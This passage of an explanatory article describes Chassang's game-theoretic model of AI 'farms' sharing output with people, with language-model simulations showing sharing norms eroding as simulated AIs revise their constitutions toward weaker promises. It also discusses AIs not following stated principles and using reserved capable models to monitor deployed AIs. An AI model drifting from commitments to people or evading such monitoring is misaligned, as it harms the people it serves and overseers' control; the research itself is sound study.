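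(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) > *u*, or *u* < (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*)

When *s* is one half, sharing farms win if fewer than a third of farms are selfish. Above a third, the selfish farms find enough partners among themselves to win.

Chassang's "altruistic enforcers" share half and refuse partners that do not promise people at least 40 per cent. They do not punish farms that share but trade with anybody, so such farms can become common and give selfish farms somebody to trade with. "Norm enforcers" punish these farms too, by also refusing partners that are not selective themselves. In a very large population, norm enforcers can fend off any small group of newcomers.

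In a finite population, random changes will eventually push the selfish farms above a third. The opposite change is harder, since enforcers must first exceed two-thirds. In Chassang's simplified version with two types and rare changes, a population of *N* farms would consist of enforcers for a fraction of the time equal to:

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1))

With only ten farms and a share of one half, this is about 0.2 per cent.

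Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which changes its behavior as pragmatic farms become more common. In the theory, pragmatic farms trade with everybody and share nothing while they are a minority, so they grow as fast as selfish farms. Once they are a majority, they exclude others, but they share only when their majority is large enough to withstand the disadvantage of sharing. If they share half at most, sharing must not begin until at least two-thirds of farms are pragmatic. The population then spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic and sharing, provided that changes are rare.

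The language-model version is less strict. A pragmatic farm sends people at least half of its beer if its partner promises to share, and 30 per cent otherwise. It applies all its trading restrictions only when people received more than 40 per cent of the previous round's beer. Below that, it requires only that a partner share something.

Chassang ran each constitution ten times for 100 rounds, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for every decision. These are the average totals:

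| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Sharing among simple altruists eroded quickly. The two kinds of unconditional enforcer, altruistic enforcers and norm enforcers, kept it up for longer. Norm enforcers lasted longest, but their sharing then collapsed more steeply. By rounds 80 to 100, people were getting only about 6 per cent of the beer in all three cases. If farms had shared 50 per cent at first and then dropped straight to 6 per cent, the averages would correspond to about 18 rounds at 50 per cent for simple altruists, 36 for altruistic enforcers and 47 for norm enforcers. The real decline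 was more gradual. Pragmatic enforcers shared more than the other enforcers at every stage, but their sharing also declined.

Norm enforcers were stricter, but they turned down so many trades that people got hardly any more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers, despite receiving a larger share. Pragmatic enforcers sent people about 25 per cent more beer than either, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (*p* of about 0.05). The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. These results are reasonable evidence that conditional enforcement slows the loss of sharing, but no constitution in the simulations prevented it.

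Failure usually came gradually rather than through a sudden turn to selfishness. As farms revised their constitutions, their promises to people became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and which seeds to plant. Refusals to trade lasted longer than generosity, and farms were still rejecting many partners at the end of the runs. AIs could use exclusion for any purpose, and selfish AIs might equally refuse to deal with those that share with people.

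The enforcers also need to know who they are dealing with. Chassang assumes that farms can see one another's principles, whereas the mutants in Ely and Szentes's economy spread because buyers cannot tell them apart. A real AI might also have a good constitution but not follow it. Chassang suggests judging AIs by their past choices instead, and training them to recognise bad behaviour in others and report it to people. He also proposes keeping some more capable models out of general use, so that people can use them to monitor widely deployed AIs that have not adapted to them.

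Finally, a refusal to trade matters only to an AI that needs trading partners. In Chassang's model, no farm can make beer alone. Chassang accepts that AIs could not police one another this way if production became highly concentrated, because an AI that grew its own barley and hops could ignore the other farms' rules.
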